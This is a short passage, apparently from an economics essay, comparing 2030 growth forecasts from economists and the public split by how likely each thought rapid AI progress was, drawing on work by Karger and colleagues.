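Surveys can also show whether people who think rapid AI progress is more likely forecast higher growth. Karger and colleagues split each group in half by the probability its members gave to rapid progress. Economists in the upper half had a median overall growth forecast of 2.6% for 2030, compared with 2.2% in the lower half, as one would expect if their forecasts reflected their beliefs. Among the public, the upper half forecast less growth than the lower half, 2.2% against 2.5%, even though it expected 3.5% under rapid progress. Anonymously publishing the gap between each respondent's stated and implied forecasts would show how many people gave the tail too little weight.
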